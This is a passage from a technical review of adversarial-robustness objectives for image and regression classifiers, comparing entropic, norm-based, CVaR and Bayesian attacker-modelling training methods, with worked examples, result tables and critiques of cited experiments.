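$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla_\theta L] + \gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(L,\nabla_\theta L),$$

where $\pi$ is the Gibbs attack distribution. The covariance appears because $\pi$ itself changes with $\theta$. If a training step cuts the mildest loss from 0.1 to 0 and leaves the other two alone, the Gibbs average rises from 1.868 to 1.875, because the attacker now picks the worst attack slightly more often, just as the spammer turned to full rewrites under filter B. In general, an attack gets a negative weight when its loss is more than $1/\gamma$ below the Gibbs average.

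If a program leaves out the covariance term, the remaining term, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla_\theta L]$, is exactly the gradient of the entropic objective. So a developer who samples Gibbs attacks and trains on them as if they were fixed inputs is minimising the entropic objective, even if she describes her objective as the average loss under a Gibbs attacker.

### Averaging probabilities is lenient

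The average likelihood gives a value below the average loss because of Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Minus the logarithm is convex, so

$$-\log \mathbb{E}\big[p(y\mid x',\theta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x',\theta)\big].$$

The two sides are equal only when the true label has the same probability under every attack. Arce and colleagues get the left-hand side for each example when they integrate the attack out of the likelihood.

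The gap can be very large. If the worst loss in the worked example rises from 2.3 to 10, so that the third attack fools the network almost completely, the average loss goes up from 1.03 to 3.60, but the negative log of the average likelihood only goes from 0.69 to 0.76. The third attack's likelihood of 0.10 was already adding little to the average, so reducing it to nearly zero has little effect. If the attacker leaves the input alone half the time, and the loss on the clean input is 0.1, the negative log of the average likelihood cannot exceed 0.1 + log 2 = 0.79, whatever the attacker does the other half of the time.

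The gradient weights show the same thing. The mildest attack gets a weight of 0.60 and the worst gets 0.07, so a defender who integrates the attack out of the likelihood trains mainly on the mildest attacks, where the network already does well. Integrating is statistically correct if the labels came from attacked inputs that nobody saw. The resulting likelihood is also the right score for a system that averages the network's predictions over many attacked copies of an input. But an attacker gives the deployed network only one attacked input, and the average loss directly measures the loss the defender suffers on it.

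### From the average to the maximum

All five objectives come from one function, $K(\gamma)=\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$. The entropic objective is $K(\gamma)/\gamma$, and the Gibbs average is the derivative $K'(\gamma)$. Setting $\gamma=-1$ in the entropic formula gives the negative log of the average likelihood. The derivative of the Gibbs average is the variance of the loss under the Gibbs distribution, so the Gibbs average never falls as $\gamma$ rises. Because $K(0)=0$, the entropic objective is the mean of the Gibbs averages over all values from 0 to $\gamma$, so it cannot exceed the Gibbs average at $\gamma$. The five objectives therefore follow the order of the table for any set of losses and any positive $\gamma$.

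As $\gamma$ goes to 0, the entropic objective and the Gibbs average both approach the average loss. For small $\gamma$, the entropic objective exceeds the average loss by about $\gamma/2$ times the variance of the loss, and the Gibbs average exceeds it by about $\gamma$ times the variance. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, both approach the maximum loss (strictly, the essential supremum, which ignores attacks with zero probability under $r$). In the worked example, the entropic objective is 1.08 at $\gamma=0.1$ and 2.19 at $\gamma=10$, while the Gibbs average is 1.12 and 2.30. Ding and colleagues use the same limit to show that their problem becomes adversarial training, although they print $\gamma=0$ where the limit should be $\gamma\to\infty$.

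With three attacks, $\gamma=10$ has nearly the same effect as $\gamma=\infty$, but with images it may be far too small. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values, counting three colours per pixel. Suppose the worst losses occur only when each value moves in a particular direction, up or down. The uniform distribution over the $\ell_\infty$ ball gives that region a probability of $2^{-3072}$. For the region to matter in $\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$, $\gamma$ times the extra loss there has to exceed about $3{,}072 \log 2 \approx 2{,}129$. If the extra loss is 10 units, $\gamma$ has to exceed about 213.

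A similar calculation shows how weak random noise is compared with FGSM. Suppose the loss is linear and its gradient has $d$ entries, one per pixel value, all of the same size $|g|$. FGSM then raises the loss by $\varepsilon d\,|g|$. The change from a uniformly random perturbation has a standard deviation of only $\varepsilon|g|\sqrt{d/3}$, because most of the small changes cancel. The FGSM increase is $\sqrt{3d}$ times this standard deviation, or 96 times for CIFAR10. The choice of $r$ can therefore matter more than the choice of average.

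### Norms of the loss

Another family of objectives also runs from the average to the maximum. In 2021 Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed the norm

$$\|L\|_q = \big(\mathbb{E}[L^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

With $q=1$ this is the average loss, and it approaches the maximum as $q$ goes to infinity. In the worked example it is 1.39 for $q=2$ and 2.06 for $q=10$. Its logarithm is the entropic objective for $\log L$, with $q$ in place of $\gamma$. They argue that the worst case gives too much weight to perturbations that almost never occur, that the average misses small but real regions of high loss, and that most people want something in between.

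The norm is hard to compute for large $q$ because a few rare perturbations with high losses dominate it, and random sampling usually misses them. Rice and colleagues use path sampling instead. They draw perturbations from a density proportional to $r$ times $L^t$ and raise $t$ in equal steps from 0 to $q$, so the draws start as plain noise and gradually move towards damaging perturbations. The estimate of the norm is the geometric mean of the losses of these draws. Each draw uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the gradient of the loss with some added randomness. For an ordinary CIFAR10 network at $q=1000$, the estimated norm was 1.2 with random sampling and 5.0 with path sampling.

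With the better estimator they compared three CIFAR10 networks:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The network trained on noise is best of the three at $q=1$ and $q=10$, and the adversarially trained one is best from $q=100$ up. So which training method is better depends on the average the defender chooses. Even $q=1000$ is far from the worst case for the first two networks.

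The norms are easier to use for evaluation than for training. On MNIST, a network trained with path sampling at $q=1000$ had a loss of 1.65 under PGD, compared with 3.49 for random sampling at the same $q$, 11.65 for ordinary training and 0.27 for adversarial training. On CIFAR10 the number of samples needed made training difficult, and Rice and colleagues left open how best to estimate the norm during training.

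### Ignoring the rarest perturbations

Instead of giving damaging perturbations more weight, a defender can ignore the worst few. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a tolerance $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and replace the maximum with

$$\rho\text{-}\mathrm{ess\,sup}\,L = \inf\big\{u : \mathbb{P}_{r}[L>u]\le\rho\big\},$$

the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of perturbations. In finance this quantity is the value-at-risk. For a loss that counts mistakes, an example is a failure only if the network gets more than a share $\rho$ of its perturbed versions wrong. Robey and colleagues call a network that passes this test probabilistically robust.

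They got the idea from fields such as control theory and chance-constrained optimisation, where engineers have found that a few rare events can make a worst-case design needlessly conservative. The idea transfers poorly to attackers. The definition does not require $r$ to predict what an attacker will do, and in their experiments $r$ is uniform over the ball, so $\rho$ is a share of the ball's volume. Random noise has a 1% chance of landing in a region with 1% of the volume, but an attacker who follows the gradient may land there every time.

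The definition also has a flaw that does not depend on attackers. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, point out that a network can misclassify a clean input and still have zero loss on it. This happens when the misclassified region around the input, such as a thin spike, fills less than a share $\rho$ of the surrounding ball. The objective therefore need not interpolate between ordinary and adversarial training, although doing so was one of the main reasons for proposing it. They instead count an example as a failure if the network misclassifies either the clean input or more than a share $\rho$ of its perturbed versions. The new objective is the ordinary error rate plus a penalty that behaves like the length of the boundary between the classes.

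Robey and colleagues also state that $\rho=1/2$ gives the average loss when $r$ is symmetric. That would require the losses to be symmetric as well as the perturbations. If the three attacks in the worked example are perturbations of −1, 0 and 1, $r$ is symmetric, but the median loss is 0.7 and the average is 1.03.

### What the algorithm minimises

A quantile of the loss is awkward to minimise by gradient descent, so Robey and colleagues train on an upper bound, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). This is the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations, and one can compute it as

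$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(L)=\inf_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\alpha,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For each example, the algorithm draws $M$ random perturbations and takes a few gradient steps on the threshold $\alpha$. It then updates $\theta$ using only the perturbations whose loss is above $\alpha$. Optimising $\alpha$ is a convex problem for any network, whereas the inner maximisation in adversarial training is not concave.

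CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile, but it emphasizes the rare perturbations that the quantile ignores. In the worked example with $\rho=1/3$, the quantile is 0.7 because it excludes the worst attack, while the CVaR is 2.3 because it depends only on that attack. Now suppose the loss counts mistakes and the network errs on a share $t$ of perturbations. The quantile is 0 until $t$ exceeds $\rho$, while CVaR is $\min(t/\rho,1)$. With a tolerance of 1%, a network that errs on 0.5% of perturbations therefore has a quantile loss of 0 and a CVaR loss of 0.5. Bungert and colleagues prove that a best classifier exists for the CVaR version with this loss, but for the original threshold they can prove it only if the classifier may give answers between 0 and 1.

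Robey and colleagues' settings make it less clear what their program minimised. They drew $M=20$ perturbations per example, so at $\rho=0.01$ the worst 1% contains 0.2 draws on average. They found that larger values of $\rho$ tended to give more probabilistic robustness, and suspected that training was unstable at small ones. They also selected $\rho$ by cross-validation from a list that went up to 4, although a share cannot exceed 1. When $\rho$ is above 1, every update lowers $\alpha$, and once $\alpha$ is below all the sampled losses, every perturbation counts equally. Training then minimises the average loss under random noise, scaled by $1/\rho$.

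### Two theorems about high dimensions and sample size

Robey and colleagues prove that ignoring a small share of perturbations can remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. They assume two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and equal, independent noise in every direction. Perturbations lie in a Euclidean ball with a radius $\varepsilon$ smaller than the length of $\mu$, and $r$ is uniform over that ball. They find the best linear classifier for each ignored share $\rho$ up to 1/2. For any fixed $\rho$ above zero, this classifier's rate of probabilistic failures exceeds the lowest possible error rate on clean inputs by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the dimension $d$ grows. For $\rho=0$, the excess does not vanish. They prove a similar result for linear regression.

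The reason is geometric. A linear classifier that gets an input right errs on more than a share $\rho$ of the ball around it only when the decision boundary is closer to the input than

$$v_\rho \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. For an input with 3,072 dimensions and $\rho=0.01$, this distance is $0.042\,\varepsilon$. So a linear classifier that resists 99% of the perturbations in the ball may resist an attacker only up to 4% of its radius. Reducing the tolerance to one in a million raises that to only about 9%. The conflict with accuracy disappears in high dimensions because the requirement itself becomes very weak.

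The sample-size theorem shows that, for any threshold $\rho_0$ below 1/2, there is a set of classifiers for which adversarial learning needs a number of examples proportional to $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$. For the same set, probabilistically robust learning with a tolerance between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$ needs only as many as ordinary learning, up to a constant. The theorem assumes a loss that counts mistakes and an $r$ that covers the whole ball without giving positive probability to any single point. Robey and colleagues call the reduction exponential, but at $\rho_0=0.01$ the logarithm is only 6.6. They construct the set for the proof so that its classifiers differ only on tiny regions that the tolerance can ignore. The theorem proves that such problems exist but doesn't show how often neural networks face them.

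### Results on images, and a retest

Robey and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers, for CIFAR10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The $\ell_\infty$ ball had radius $\varepsilon=0.3$ for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets. They tested each image with 100 random perturbations. The last column below gives the share of all test images that the network classified correctly under at least 99 of the 100 perturbations.

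| Data | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Right on 99% of random perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Ordinary | 94.4 | 1.3 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR10 | Random noise | 94.2 | 1.1 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR10 | Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4 | 47.1 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR10 | CVaR | 93.8 | 0.7 | 88.6 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.4 | 2.7 | 89.4 |
| SVHN | Random noise | 94.7 | 2.1 | 89.9 |
| SVHN | Adversarial (PGD) | 91.2 | 44.9 | 83.8 |
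| SVHN | CVaR | 95.0 | 3.1 | 91.7 |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.4 | 0.0 | 96.7 |
| MNIST | Random noise | 99.4 | 5.2 | 97.3 |
| MNIST | Adversarial (PGD) | 99.2 | 94.5 | 98.3 |
| MNIST | CVaR | 99.3 | 26.0 | 98.5 |

CVaR training kept nearly all the clean accuracy and did best against random perturbations on all three datasets. But on CIFAR10 and SVHN its accuracy under PGD was about the same as with ordinary training, so it gave almost no protection against an attacker. Robey and colleagues also tested Rice and colleagues' norm on CIFAR10. Clean accuracy fell to 85.1%, and the network was right on 99% of random perturbations for only 74.8% of images, fewer than with ordinary training. An entropic objective raised clean accuracy to 93.2% and the share of images to 76.5%. Its accuracy under PGD was 8.9%, compared with 3.2% for the norm.

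Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested CVaR training in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 networks on seven datasets. They concluded that adversarial training usually gives more probabilistic robustness than methods designed to provide it. They also reported a possible inconsistency in Robey and colleagues' code, which, unlike *PRBench*, includes images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation.

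This difference explains much of the disagreement. Under Robey and colleagues' published definition, a misclassified image counts as a failure unless noise happens to correct it, so including such images gives more accurate networks an advantage. Such corrections should be rare, so dividing or multiplying by clean accuracy approximately converts one measure into the other. The table does this for the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10.

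| Training | Robey and colleagues: all images (%) | Robey and colleagues: correctly classified only (%) | *PRBench*: all images (%) | *PRBench*: correctly classified only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| Random noise | 79.2 | 84.1 | 89.4 | 94.9 |
| CVaR | 88.6 | 94.4 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.3 | 97.6 | 82.2 | 98.0 |

Among correctly classified images, adversarial training scores higher than CVaR in both sets of experiments. Among all images, CVaR scores higher in both, though only by one point in the retest. A defender who wants the most right answers under random noise should count all the images. Counting only the correctly classified ones measures how stable the right answers are.

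The retest raises a more serious doubt about whether CVaR is better than plain noise. In Robey and colleagues' table, training on random noise made no difference on CIFAR10, but in the benchmark it was the best of the four methods when scored over all images. Noise training took 3 seconds per pass through the data, adversarial training took 30, and CVaR took 61, although Robey and colleagues had presented CVaR as needing much less computation than adversarial training. The benchmark's CVaR network had a clean accuracy of only 89.9%, four points below Robey and colleagues' figure, so the two groups may have used different settings. It scored 33% under PGD but 0% under two other attacks, which suggests that PGD had failed to find the perturbations that fool it.

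The newest method for probabilistic robustness shows how easily an algorithm can switch between the five objectives. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) sample Gibbs attacks with Gaussian noise as the reference distribution, then multiply each attack's gradient by a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma L}$. They prove that, with enough attacks per image, the result converges to the gradient of the average loss under the noise alone, because the weight cancels the factor $e^{\gamma L}$ that made damaging attacks more likely. For speed, their program draws one attack per image and replaces $\gamma$ in the weight with a small number such as 0.001. The weights are then almost equal and barely cancel that factor, so the program comes close to minimising the entropic objective instead.

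On CIFAR10 with a ResNet-18, this network kept its correct answers under 80.6% of the strongest random perturbations, compared with 77.0% for an adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy was about the same for both, but accuracy under PGD was 32.5% for this network and 45.8% for the adversarially trained one.

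## How is a network trained against an attacker whose methods are uncertain?

Uniform noise is easy to sample, but few attackers choose their changes at random. An attack distribution based on ARA should reflect what the defender believes about someone who wants the network to fail. The Madrid statisticians and their co-authors have published two methods of training on such distributions. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach*, the defender simulates an attacker who follows the gradient unpredictably. In the second method, Arce and colleagues fit a Bayesian neural network to a probability model of the attack.

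### An attacker with unpredictable habits

For a full ARA forecast, the defender would have to find the attacker's best change to each image for every draw from $F$, and she would need a penalty for every change to a pixel. The preprint simplifies this by simulating an attacker who always wants to lower the probability of the true label, so the defender is unsure only of his methods and of what he knows about the network. Gallego Alcalá, whose thesis uses the same simulator, notes that the defender could sample from a full ARA model instead.

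The simulator changes an input in steps:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x^t,\theta)\big) + \xi^t, \qquad \xi^t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,2\alpha I).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\xi^t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $2\alpha$ per pixel. Without the noise, these are the steps of PGD, minus the projection of the input back into a ball.

The noise makes each run end at a different image. The defender can also draw the step size from a beta distribution, rescaled to exclude very small and very large steps, and the number of steps from a Poisson distribution. With a mean of three steps, about 5% of the Poisson draws are zero, and in those runs the simulated attacker leaves the input unchanged. If the defender is unsure which algorithm the attacker prefers, she can toss a coin in each run to choose between the FGSM gradient and the gradient from another attack,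 such as Carlini and Wagner's, which tries to raise a wrong label's score above the true label's.

The attacker may also be unsure of the network's parameters $\theta$. To represent this, the defender trains several networks and lets him compute gradients on those instead of on one known network. She trains them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to each training step. The noise keeps the parameters moving, and over a long run they visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. In each round, the defender simulates attacks and updates every network on equal amounts of clean and attacked data. The finished classifier averages the networks' predictions.

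This attacker knows slightly less than a white-box attacker. His uncertainty about the network is the defender's posterior, so he has the correct architecture and networks fitted to the defender's training data. An outsider who had to guess the architecture would know less about the network.

The formula adds more noise than it appears to. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the step size is 0.01 and the attacker takes ten steps. The gradient then moves a pixel by at most 0.1, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. The gradient still causes most of the increase in the loss, because its small changes add up over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image while the noise mostly cancels out. For a linear loss with gradient entries of equal size, the increase due to the gradient would be about six times the standard deviation of the change due to noise. But the resulting images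 would be visibly grainy, unlike the nearly invisible changes that adversarial training was designed for, and a network trained on them would also be trained heavily on plain noise.

Gallego Alcalá argues that the training procedure samples from the posterior given a mixture of clean and attacked data. The argument works for a fixed data set, but the procedure makes new attacks as the parameters change, so there is no fixed set to condition on.

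Bayesian Adversarial Learning, a method that Nanyang Ye and Zhanxing Zhu published in 2018, alternates between drawing parameters with probability proportional to $e^{-L}p(\theta)$ and drawing attacked data with probability proportional to $e^{L}$, reduced by a penalty for large changes. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution has both of these conditionals. The conditional for the parameters requires the joint distribution to be $e^{-L}p(\theta)$ times a function of the data alone, but the conditional for the attacks requires that function to include a factor of $e^{2L}$, which depends on $\theta$. The ARA simulator also pushes inputs towards high loss while training pushes parameters towards low loss, so the same objection seems to apply if one reads the procedure as sampling from a joint posterior. As Arce and colleagues say of the 2018 method, this is a problem of interpretation,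 and the algorithm may still be useful.

### Logits, energy and a gap of 0.070

The preprint trains with an objective of four terms, two of which compare the network's output on a clean input with its output on the simulated attack. Write $f_\theta(x)[y]$ for the raw score, or logit, that the network gives to label $y$ before it converts the scores to probabilities. The energy of an input summarises all its scores in one number:

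$$E_\theta(x) = -\log\sum_{y} \exp\big(f_\theta(x)[y]\big).$$

Cross-entropy is minus the true label's logit minus the energy, so an attack changes the loss by

$$L(\theta,x',y)-L(\theta,x,y) = \big(f_\theta(x)[y]-f_\theta(x')[y]\big) + \big(E_\theta(x)-E_\theta(x')\big).$$

An attack that changes neither the true label's logit nor the energy has no effect on the loss, which is a good reason to control both.

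The logit term comes from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), which reported that it raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 1.5% to 27.9% under a white-box PGD attack. Later testers found a much smaller benefit, and the robustness they measured depended heavily on how they set up PGD. Any defence that uses such a term could seem more robust than it is, because a penalty can make the worst attack harder for PGD to find without removing it.

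On MNIST, the preprint gives the energy gap between clean and attacked images as 2.204 for an undefended network, 1.763 after adversarial training and 0.070 after ARA training. One can read $e^{-E}$ as an unnormalised probability density for the input, which treats the classifier as a model of which images are likely. A gap of 2.204 then means that the densities of an image and its attacked version differ by a factor of about 9. Adversarial training lowers this factor to about 6, and ARA training lowers it to 1.07, so the ARA network gives an attacked image almost the same density as the original.

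Accuracy under attack is better evidence of stable predictions than a small energy gap, which can occur even when predictions change. For example, if an attack changes the scores for two labels from (3, 0) to (0, 3), the energy stays the same, but the predicted label flips and the loss rises from 0.05 to 3.05. The gap also depends on the scale of the scores, so networks with the same predicted labels can have different gaps. And since the ARA objective has an energy term and ordinary adversarial training has none, a low gap partly confirms that the optimisation worked.

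Gallego Alcalá reports accuracy for a version of the method without the logit and energy terms. The two-layer network classified 99% of clean MNIST digits correctly, but only about 50% under the strongest FGSM attack. ARA training kept accuracy higher than adversarial training did under both FGSM and PGD, especially for strong attacks, so it can outperform adversarial training without the two extra terms. But ARA training also averages several networks and uses attacks of varying length with added noise. Averaging networks often improves accuracy even without attacks in training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from accounting for uncertainty about the attacker.

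The thesis also tests ARA training on spam detection, where a logistic regression classified 94.6% of attacked test emails correctly and a neural network 96.0%. Without the defence, the same kinds of model scored 93.1% and 93.7% on unattacked emails. Gallego Alcalá suggests that the simulated attacker acts as a regulariser, discouraging the model from relying on accidents of the training data. The attacks may also have made spam easier to detect, because the attacker changes only spam and a model that has seen his changes can treat them as a sign of it. If the test attacks were aimed at the undefended models, the defended ones were never tested against an attacker who had studied them.

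Gradient noise did not contribute to that result, because the spam attack changes words, which are discrete. The only remaining uncertainty was the attacker's about the defender's parameters, represented by five posterior samples. In the 2024 journal version, Gallego and colleagues still present training against simulated attacks as the option for large problems. For smaller ones, they propose inferring the original item from the attacked one when the classifier is in use.

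### A posterior for networks under attack

Proposition 3 replaces Arce and colleagues' stochastic channel with a point mass, but the channel can also be plain Gaussian noise, a standard attack with random settings or added noise, a mixture of several attacks, or a second neural network that learns to attack. They call the posterior whose likelihood averages over the channel the "robust posterior".

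After training, the classifier makes predictions like any other Bayesian neural network, by averaging over networks drawn from this distribution. The defence adds no time per prediction, but with the slowest channel, an MNIST training step took 4.69 milliseconds, compared with 2.48 for ordinary training.

Nobody can compute the robust posterior exactly, so Arce and colleagues use variational inference. They choose a simple family of distributions $q_\psi(\theta)$, in which every weight has its own independent normal distribution, and $\psi$ lists the means and variances. They then look for the member of the family closest to the posterior. The usual way is to maximise the evidence lower bound,

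$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_\psi}\Big[\sum_i\log\mathbb{E}_{x_i'}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big]\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The difficulty is the logarithm of an average. If a program replaces the average with a few sampled attacks, the logarithm is wrong on average, and so is its gradient. Arce and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to move the logarithm inside, which gives a lower bound on the lower bound:

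$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_\psi}\Big[\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{x_i'}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big]\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

A program can estimate this gradient without bias from a single sampled network and a single sampled attack per example.

The step changes the defence by replacing the average of probabilities with the average loss. As a result, Arce and colleagues' training gives damaging attacks much more weight than their own likelihood would.

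Under the new objective, $q_\psi$ no longer approximates the robust posterior. Apart from its sign, the objective is an expected loss plus a KL divergence from the prior, which is what Bissiri, Holmes and Walker minimise in their rule for updating beliefs with a loss function. Here, the loss is the average loss under the channel. Channels that use the true label, as the gradient attacks and the learned attacker do in the experiments, do not give a valid likelihood, but they can be used under this interpretation because an average loss does not need one.

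In their supplement, Arce and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gradient of the original bound. It weights each sampled attack by the probability that the network still assigns to the true label, so the least damaging attacks count most. The estimate is biased, but the bias vanishes as the number of samples grows.

### Five channels on handwritten digits

The classification experiments use MNIST and a small convolutional network with two blocks, of 16 and 32 filters. Attacks stay within a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$ from the original image. The basic training attack takes one step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient and then adds Gaussian noise.

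The channel OS uses only these one-step attacks. OS50 mixes them in equal parts with clean data, which also receives Gaussian noise according to the supplement. With probability 0.4, MIX adds only noise to the input. Otherwise it picks one of three one-step attacks with equal probability. One raises cross-entropy, one is based on Carlini and Wagner's loss, and one makes the prediction more uncertain. In NN, a second network takes the image and its label and returns a mean and a standard deviation for the change to each pixel. The program first trains this network to raise the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the attacks it generates. NN50 adds an equal amount of clean data.

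Arce and colleagues tested each classifier at $\varepsilon=2$ against a single-step gradient attack, 50-step PGD, and PGD⁺, which uses 25 steps to cause errors and 25 to raise uncertainty. The last column gives the average cross-entropy under PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | One step | PGD | PGD⁺ | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training, as implemented | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 14.90 |
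| OS | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 5.62 |
| OS50 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 3.56 |
| MIX | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 2.88 |
| NN | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 10.70 |
| NN50 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 4.64 |

MIX is the best of the trained defences in every column, although its training attacks had half the strength of the test attacks ($\varepsilon=1$). Under PGD it gets 70% of images right, but its average loss is higher than 2.30, which is the loss of a classifier that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. MIX must therefore be very confident in many of its mistakes.

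OS and NN lose accuracy on clean images because they never train on them. In Bayesian terms, the share of clean data in training is the defender's probability that nobody attacks, which is zero for both channels. The loss is severe for NN, perhaps because its learned attacker can change an image by any amount (the supplement states no limit).

Arce and colleagues also tried two defences that leave training unchanged and average over possible original images at prediction time. These defences were more accurate under PGD (0.81 and 0.77) but less accurate on clean images (0.89 and 0.87). The more accurate one took about 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for a standard prediction.

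In another test, half the images were digits and half were clothing, which the classifier should reject. The attacker made the classifier uncertain about the digits and certain about the clothing. The defender discarded the half of the images with the most uncertain predictions, and the researchers measured accuracy on the rest. At every attack strength, MIX and NN50 beat the defences applied at the time of use. So the gains from training extend to the network's uncertainty estimates, at least on this task.

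### A weak opponent for the new methods

The most striking difference in the table is under PGD, where adversarial training has an accuracy of 0.14 and OS50 has 0.67. Arce and colleagues call OS50 the stochastic equivalent of their adversarial training baseline and attribute the difference to the probabilistic formulation. But the baseline does not represent adversarial training well. It takes one gradient step where Mądry and colleagues take many, and half of its training data are clean. Its objective is therefore the average of the clean loss and the loss under one approximate attack, which would differ from the min-max objective even if the attack were perfect.

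A defender who trains this way already has an attack distribution, which gives probability one half to no attack and one half to a one-step attack. The comparison with OS50 tests whether adding Gaussian noise to that distribution helps. In both cases, the defender is uncertain about what the attacker will do.

The baseline's scores are also strangely low. It classifies only 44% of images correctly after a single-step attack, although networks trained on one-step attacks sometimes learn to resist them while remaining vulnerable to longer ones. Its average loss on clean images is 2.82 despite an accuracy of 87%, so the loss on its mistakes averages up to 22, and a loss of 22 means that the network gave the true label a probability of less than one in a billion. Robey and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost very little clean accuracy on MNIST and still resisted PGD. They used a different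 ball and an ordinary network, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the baseline was badly tuned or that one-step training works poorly for Bayesian networks.

OS50 and the baseline should be the same method when the noise is set to zero, so raising the noise gradually and recording when accuracy under PGD improves would help to explain the gap. The tables also omit a network trained on noise alone, although the supplement defines such a channel. Without that result, readers can't tell how much of OS50's robustness comes from noise and how much from combining noise with attacks. A baseline trained on 50-step PGD would show whether any of the channels improves on adversarial training as most developers practise it.

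It is also unclear how far the successful channels represent beliefs about an attacker. Arce and colleagues set the weights in MIX by hand and chose one-step attacks to save computation. The channel does not depend on what an attacker would gain or spend. NN50 is even further from ARA. Its second network learns to maximise the classifier's expected loss, and an attacker with that goal does best by putting all his probability on the most damaging inputs. So NN50 is more like min-max training, with clean data added and a network in place of PGD, than a forecast of an uncertain opponent. Its good results support learned attacks but provide little evidence about the value of averaging.

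Arce and colleagues argue that training on a distribution of attacks can protect against kinds of attack not used in training. Their results support a modest version of this claim, since MIX and OS50 were trained on single-step attacks and held up fairly well against 50-step ones. But all the test attacks follow gradients within the same Euclidean ball, and MIX's training already included attacks that raise uncertainty. An attack that doesn't use gradients, or one that rotates the digits, would be a harder test.

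### Regression, and a data set where the defences hardly help

For regression, Arce and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 16 units each. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical size of the prediction error, for data sets on wine quality, the energy efficiency of buildings and house prices in California. The attacks again have $\varepsilon=2$.

| Data | Training | Clean | PGD | PGD⁺ |
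|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | No defence | 0.75 | 15.19 | 22.47 |
| Wine | Adversarial training, as implemented | 0.76 | 6.46 | 8.60 |
| Wine | MIX | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Wine | NN50 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Energy | No defence | 2.32 | 8.55 | 9.73 |
| Energy | Adversarial training, as implemented | 2.41 | 6.26 | 8.59 |
| Energy | MIX | 2.27 | 2.93 | 4.69 |
| Energy | NN50 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 5.91 |
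| California | No defence | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| California | Adversarial training, as implemented | 0.31 | 1.69 | 3.82 |
| California | MIX | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| California | NN50 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

On the wine data, the channels prevent almost all of the damage. The errors without a defence are so large partly because the predictions aren't limited to the range of wine scores, 0 to 10. Clipping them to that range would keep the error at 10 or less without any special training. On the energy data, MIX and NN50 also clearly reduce the errors under attack. Their small advantages on clean data mean little, since the standard deviations over three test sets are around 1.

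The California results, in the supplement, are less favourable. MIX has a larger error than the undefended network under PGD (0.52 against 0.43), the single-step attack and the attack on uncertainty, and a smaller error only under PGD⁺. NN50 improves on the undefended network by 0.02 under PGD but has a much larger error on clean data. Under PGD, the adversarially trained network's error is four times the undefended network's, which is another reason to doubt the baseline.

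As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated either method's experiments or tried the methods on larger image collections. Gallego Alcalá and Arce et al. both used small digit classifiers on MNIST, where ordinary adversarial training already works well. A better attack distribution could reduce errors much more on CIFAR10, where adversarial training leaves far more of them.

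## What happens when attacks are sampled in proportion to the damage they do?

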